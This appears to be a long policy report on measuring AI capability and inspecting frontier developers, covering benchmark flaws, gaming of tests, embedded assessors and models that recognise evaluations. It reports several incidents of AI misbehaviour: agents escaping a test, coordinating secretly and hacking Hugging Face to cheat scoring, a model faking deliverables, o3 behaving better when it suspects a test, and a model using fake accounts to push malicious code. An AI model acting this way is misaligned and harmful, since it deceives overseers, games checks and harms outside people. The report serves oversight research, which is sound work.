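Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. In other cases, Stanford (2025) researchers warn, faulty questions can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Score changes can cause problems for regulators even when the ranking holds. If a rule applied to any model scoring above 60% on FrontierMath, the audit could have brought a model under the rule even though the model itself hadn't changed.

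### Three instruments and their readings

METR's time horizons became harder to measure in 2026 because models got too good for its tasks. In January, Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast felt much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

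The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), tested several ways of handling errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. Horizons since 2023 have doubled about every 131 days under METR's 2026 suite.

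Task length, the unit in which time horizons are measured, is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond thirty minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

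The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one overall level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It estimates all of them together from the scores. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On a benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.2, a model at 169 on the index should score 97.8% and one at 174 should score 99.2%, so the benchmark barely separates them. On a harder benchmark with D = 170 and the same slope, they should score 45% and 69%. The index gives more weight to benchmarks that still separate models, which lets it compare models released years apart.

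Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain is roughly four months of progress.

A gap on the index can be converted into a difference in METR's horizon, though the conversion may no longer hold. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings, which is a factor of about 28. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, so Fable 5.2's would be about 100 hours, but nobody has measured a horizon that long. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of truly equal size. If that's right,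 the index can still show that one model is ahead of another, but there is no definite answer to how much better it is.

Evidence from real work gives another reason to distrust the conversion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar conversion for an 80% success rate and compares the results with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, but it would take a lot of them to explain a factor of 33. Part of the gap comes from the conversion rather than from METR's own measurements.

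*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models. Epoch AI gave models its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a month later these two newer models, which topped Epoch AI's own index, still fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

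Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields from architecture to video animation. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. According to Ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), human graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the share of projects that pass.

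When the index came out, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects. The best score had risen 16-fold in roughly a year. A government report finalized in July and published in November would have understated it by more than half.

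The rise is too large to be due to chance, since with 240 projects the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way. Better set-ups explain part of it. By July a second agent inspected the agents' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project, against $50 for its rivals. This may not matter to a labour ministry, since an employer can buy the better set-up too. But someone who wants to know how fast the models themselves are improving would have to rerun an old model with the new set-up.

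The result also complicates Naam's case. Naam finds that progress on real research tasks at OpenAI was much slower than the forecasts predicted, while scores on real freelance projects more than doubled in four months. Both can be true, because making an animation and doing AI research are very different jobs. A government that wants to know how well AI does either job should look at a test of that job.

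Human grading makes the Remote Labor Index slow and expensive, but AI graders can't yet replace it. The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the index, tried AI graders and found that they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect this only by opening the 3D model.

| Instrument | What the number means | Recent reading | Main weakness |
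|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working time of tasks a model completes half the time | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (early 2026) | Too few long tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Position on a scale fitted to many benchmarks | Claude Fable 5.2: 174 (November 2026) | Repeats the flaws of its benchmarks |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects a client would accept | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% (November 2026) | Expensive grading, and results depend on the budget |

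### When the measure becomes a target

A model that scores far above average on a test has probably been a bit lucky as well as good. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If reliability is 0.7 and a model scores 20 points above average, the best estimate of its real advantage is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points.

Optimising for the test lowers reliability further. Suppose the variance of the scores is 100, of which 70 comes from ability and 30 from luck. Developers then start training on tasks that resemble the test, some much more than others, which adds 40 to the variance that is unrelated to general ability. Reliability falls to 70 ÷ 140 = 0.5, and the same 20-point lead now suggests a real advantage of only 10 points. If every developer gained the same amount from such training, comparisons between models would be unaffected,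 but all the scores would be too high.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, in writing about monetary policy. Once people know which measure they will be judged by, they work on improving it and neglect what it was meant to measure. Schools teach to the test, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only while the test ran.

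Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI makes the gaming of tests worse because no person has to do it. At Volkswagen, engineers had to understand the test and design a way round it. In AI, they write, benchmarks become "direct inputs to the reward function", the formula that scores a model's attempts during training. Training then adapts the model to the test automatically, and more single-mindedly than people would. On this view, replacing a benchmark that has stopped being useful with a better one helps only temporarily, because the new one will fail in the same way.

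Running a test on a finished model doesn't normally change its weights, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. A benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains on it or something like it, or uses the scores to choose between versions.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to do these things, though, and can also do them by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data. Training can favour benchmark tasks even when it includes no benchmark questions. Much of developers' progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works best where a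 computer can check the answer. Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so models improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks contain, even if every developer behaves properly.

METR's update of November 2026 fits this explanation. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes this work, adds that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

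Gasser and colleagues want regulators to check regularly whether each test still measures what it was meant to, and to let tests expire unless someone revalidates them. They also want several separate scores to replace single overall ones. Epoch AI's data give good reason for this. Relative to their overall index scores, Anthropic's models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics (Epoch AI, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, 2026). A regulator worried about hacking could underestimate these models by looking only at the overall index.

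### Private tests, new tasks and field trials

The simplest defence against models seeing test questions in training is to keep the questions secret. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones makes little difference to most models' time horizons. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR traces the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 may have seen these problems in training or may just be good at that kind of work, and the scores alone don't show which.

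Outsiders can't check secret test questions for mistakes. The FrontierMath audit found errors in 42% of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written them. Checking is even harder if a government classifies a test, as the United States has done with a cyber benchmark. An observing institution could let a few outside reviewers inspect a random sample of the questions, and publish questions once it has retired them.

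New tasks help with both memorisation and saturation, but they also change the results of models that have not themselves changed. In its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. To keep the trend comparable, testers have to run old models on the new tasks. METR could do this for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. This is another reason for governments to have developers preserve old models.

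Field trials are harder to train for, because they measure what people achieve with a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Without random assignment, the better researchers might have chosen the better model and made it look more useful than it is.

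The pilot covered only one task, whose result was easy to measure, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as choosing a research direction or judging someone else's argument. Trials also take much longer than benchmarks, and people's time is expensive. An observing institution could run benchmarks on every major release and a field trial two or three times a year, with the same models in both. If benchmark scores kept rising while the speed-up in the trials stayed at 1.8, the institution should replace the benchmarks.

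## Inspecting developers from the inside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which lets them send prompts over the internet and read the model's answers. They usually get a near-final version shortly before release. This is a sensible way to find out what customers could do with the model, but evaluators learn little from it about how the model behaved during training or what the company's own AI agents are doing.

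In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July, that covered deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate). On the evening of 8 July, agents inside OpenAI had started the message board they would use to coordinate the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, later estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI hadn't released the main model involved, so even a perfect test of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have examined that model.

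Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this problem is general. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where agents run.

A test of the finished model can also miss what happened in training. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear, because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Testers who have only the final version can't tell whether training removed the problem or just its visible signs. If they also have earlier checkpoints,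 they can at least find out that there was a problem.

Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to host embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

### Systems, staff and documents

An assessor with access to live systems can run the kind of staged sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose and see whether anyone looks at the monitoring's alerts in time. A company's own figures may not settle whether its monitoring works, because high coverage of one category of activity can leave a gap in another. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Live testing can set off false alarms or interrupt people's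 work, though the company can limit this by labeling the assessor's traffic.

Staff can tell an assessor things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts their colleagues tend to ignore. An assessor who sits in on meetings can also see whether the company follows its written procedure when it decides whether to release a model. But staff may be more guarded when an assessor is around, or move awkward conversations to channels the assessor can't see.

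Documents include incident logs, records of agents' actions, board minutes and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use). These documents help an assessor decide which systems to test and whom to question. Comparing all these sources is more useful than relying on one. Suppose a policy requires every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. An engineer might mention that some teams have exceptions, and the permission records would then show how many.

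Working on site can also be safer for the company than giving outsiders remote access. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might reach the model too. In the office, assessors can use company laptops and leave sensitive material in the building.

### The first two cases

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a category of agent activity that the monitors didn't cover. Anthropic fixed that gap within 24 hours. METR described another weakness as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have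 missed it.

METR's account of the exercise doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert. The findings went into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered detailed questions, but METR had attacked the monitoring from inside at only one of them. METR relied much more on what the other three told it to judge how well they monitored their agents.

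The second case was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring software worked so that they could cheat.

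Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they asked how the company had compiled its data and pointed out what was missing. On the last visit they received a more complete set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have been based on worse data.

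The three investigators were on site for six days, which gave them at most 18 person-days, not much more than the 15 or so working days that METR's one assessor spent at Anthropic. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Each investigator would have had to read about 70 a day to finish them on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.

The limits on access mattered more. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. OpenAI also set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which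 OpenAI said had been going on since May. The investigators therefore gave a detailed account of one week but did not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

Investigators who cannot query the model have a much harder time establishing causes. A transcript records only what an agent did on one occasion. With access to the model, investigators could have recreated similar situations, changed one thing at a time and counted the results. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. If the model cheated in 60 of 100 reruns with an impossible task and in 5 of 100 with a solvable one, the impossible tasks would explain much of the cheating.

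According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

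### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three as a minimum, and later other areas, such as protection against theft of weights |
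| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
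| On what terms? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee responsible for safety, then the board |

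The case for keeping assessors at a company continuously is that companies change their models, monitoring and permissions all the time. If assessors come for three weeks in every 13, and a problem is equally likely to begin at any moment, it has a 77% chance (10 weeks out of 13) of beginning while they are away. Such a problem will have existed for five weeks, on average, by the time they return. Continuous assessors also wouldn't need a new contract and new laptops before they could look into an incident.

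However, assessors who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the staff may become reluctant to embarrass the assessors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' coworkers outside the company periodically review the findings. They would also accept regular visits of flexible length for now where there are too few assessors for a continuous presence.

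Each way of timing those visits has a weakness. A developer that chooses the date may pick one when it expects good results. A fixed schedule gives it time to prepare. If visits follow major changes, inspectors depend on the developer to report those changes, many of which outsiders couldn't notice. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced, but an AI company may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure access. A team that already works there avoids this delay because it has passed those checks.

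The weakest recommendation is probably the one on reporting serious problems. If an assessor had found the Medicare breach in OpenAI's logs in July 2026, the recommended starting point would have had them tell a senior employee and perhaps the board, but no one would have had to tell Australia until the next quarterly report, if then. Charnock and colleagues want assessors eventually to be able to alert governments in particularly serious cases where the company has failed to act. They leave this out of the starting point because it might put off developers, who can still refuse to host assessors. In the meantime, they want agreements to preserve assessors' rights as whistleblowers.

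### OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September 2026, promising "employee-like access". Within ten days, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors' work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

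On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. This report has already mentioned three of them. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
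| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets the priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
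| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to help monitor and debug it | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes following models through training, evaluation and internal use, rather than testing only a finished model. The team will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. An API test could properly address only whether tests can provoke subversion. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and access to selected researchers.

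Even so, many safety researchers complained that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal, as well as selected tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

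In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

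Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also says the agreements don't meet the promise, but welcomes them because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

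The critics are right about the promise, as Transluce's own description largely confirms. How much the shortfall matters depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of OpenAI's tests from the tests themselves and the transcripts. Apollo has to find out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and the person who saw something strange may well not be on the approved list of staff it can talk to, so the restrictions could hide the evidence it needs.

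### How much confidence access can buy

Readers of an assessment need to know how much the assessors had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice as of January 2026. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. They take less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

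The more access auditors have, the more confidence a clean result justifies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. Auditors who read only the documents it gives them would find the problem 20% of the time, and auditors with deep access would find it 80% of the time. Neither group raises false alarms. If the auditors find nothing, the chance of a hidden problem falls only to about 8% with the first group, but to about 2% with the second. Both groups could truthfully report "we found no serious problem", so readers need to know the auditors' level of access as well as the result.

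Deep access to one part of a company isn't enough for a high assurance level. The Hugging Face investigators read raw reasoning that few outsiders see, but they couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's four new assessments could each be thorough and still not provide the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires, because nobody is responsible for examining what none of them covers.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under this rule, METR's findings about Anthropic's monitors in March would lapse once Anthropic replaced the monitors. To stop companies from looking for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

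### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling commitments it had made under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. As Mowshowitz points out, it didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Under a December 2026 statement, six companies will hire external auditors by 31 December, but the statement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

A hiring deadline is easy to check but doesn't guarantee much. A company could sign a contract on the last day and then spend a year negotiating with the auditors over access. Hiring an auditor also doesn't commit the company to an embedded assessment, because an auditor can work from selected documents without seeing a live system.

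A deadline for the first public report would be more useful. If the six companies followed the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, auditors hired on 31 December would publish by the end of March 2027. Even much slower audits could be published before those that Illinois will require from 2028.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers' most obvious objection is that assessors will learn trade secrets, including some they weren't looking for. They may overhear a conversation about a new training method or see the method on someone's screen.

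Bank and nuclear inspectors have worked with sensitive information for decades. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go only to agreed "strategic points" within a nuclear facility. The country being inspected can send someone to accompany them and can object to individual inspectors.

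Locked rooms and escorts protect documents better than ideas, and an AI company's most valuable secret may be an idea that an assessor can remember. A ban on working for competitors would help more. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. That rule mainly protects the examiner's independence, so AI companies would need a version that also covers their rivals. A one-year ban might work unusually well in AI, where a year-old method may no longer be worth much. Charnock and colleagues note that assessors under such a ban could be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

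The legal objection is harder to answer, because an assessor's notes and reports can end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that invites assessors in may therefore be creating evidence against itself, while a rival that refuses has no such evidence to hand over. Developers and assessors can agree to warn each other of legal demands and to ask courts for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, because assessments are meant to find things that may be embarrassing.

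Inspection of banks and nuclear plants avoids much of this unfairness because it is compulsory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and American bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at the largest banks, those with assets above $500 billion. None of these banks can gain an advantage by turning the examiners away. This is a good argument for legally requiring embedded assessments, at least for the largest developers, once a few voluntary ones have shown what works.

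Assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, but much of the work resembles bringing in a new employee, and standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce it. Forgoing assessments can take more time and money. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

The shortage of assessors may be a tighter limit than developers' time. METR took part in both of the early cases and is now also one of OpenAI's four assessors. An American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Two at each of six AI companies would come to 12 people, and teams the size of Apollo's would come to 36. All of them would need to understand frontier training well enough to challenge the people who do it, and most could probably earn more working for a developer.

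## What conclusions the evidence can support

After reading a company's logs, testing its models and questioning its staff, an assessor still has to decide what the evidence shows. It may support the statement that the search found no sabotage, but not the much larger claim that the models are not disposed to sabotage anything. In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's larger claims, and more than once it agreed with the conclusion without accepting the argument for it.

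### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered the models the company had on 15 July. One part assesses the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument consists of eight claims, which amount to this:

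- The models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and the expected harm is low if it appears only in some contexts.
- Safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophes that misalignment might otherwise cause.
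- Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and there is little risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

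Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

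How long an agreement like this lasts depends on the reason for it. If METR had been convinced that Anthropic's training reliably produces good dispositions, the finding might have carried over to the next model. A finding that rests on limited capability expires as capability grows. METR published its review 97 days after the date the report covered. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR's 2026 suite suggests, that length grew by about two-thirds in the interval. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so it may also be hard to notice when such a finding has expired.

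METR had faced a similar case in the spring. In February, Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence was mainly the survey of 16 staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. This matters because each person was 6% of the sample. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

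In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since a warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high. But a reader who saw only the word "low" in both reviews would have missed that the safety margin now looked smaller.

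### When a model recognises the test

Evidence about dispositions comes largely from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92. Models and people both did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

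Test recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. In tests unlike those it had trained on, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this part of its reasoning, the model took covert actions less often if it thought it was in a test and more often if it didn't. Some of the improvement therefore came from test recognition, and the model might not behave as well outside tests.

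Studies that count how often a model writes that it suspects a test will miss cases where it recognises the test without mentioning it. So a low rate doesn't show that recognition is rare.

A worked example shows how much a model's recognition of the test can weaken a clean result. Suppose 10% of models like the one under test are misaligned. The test catches 60% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and passes every aligned model. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned. If none of those 100 recognises the test, it catches 60 and passes the other 40, along with all 900 aligned models. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 40 in 940, or about 4%.

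Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. Of the 100 misaligned models, 80 pass this way. The test catches 12 of the remaining 20 and misses 8. Altogether, 88 misaligned models pass along with the 900 aligned ones, so a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 9%. In the earlier example, the regulator should allow a release only if that chance is below 5%. By that threshold, the regulator should allow the release after a clean result if misaligned models can't recognise the test, but delay it if they recognise it this often.

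Running more tests may not help much. It depends on whether a model that recognises one test also recognises the others.

| Chance of misalignment after clean results | 1 test | 3 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never recognises tests | 4.3% | 0.7% | About 0.001% |
| Model has a separate 80% chance of recognising each test | 8.9% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% of misaligned models recognise every test, and the rest recognise none | 8.9% | 8.3% | 8.2% |

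The table generously assumes that the tests are otherwise independent. In the last row, even a million clean tests wouldn't lower the chance below about 8%, because the models that recognise every test always pass. An observer who reported only the number of tests would make this evidence look far stronger than it is.

In 2026 a dispute about test recognition followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That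 is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Better scores can't show which explanation is right, because either cause would produce them.

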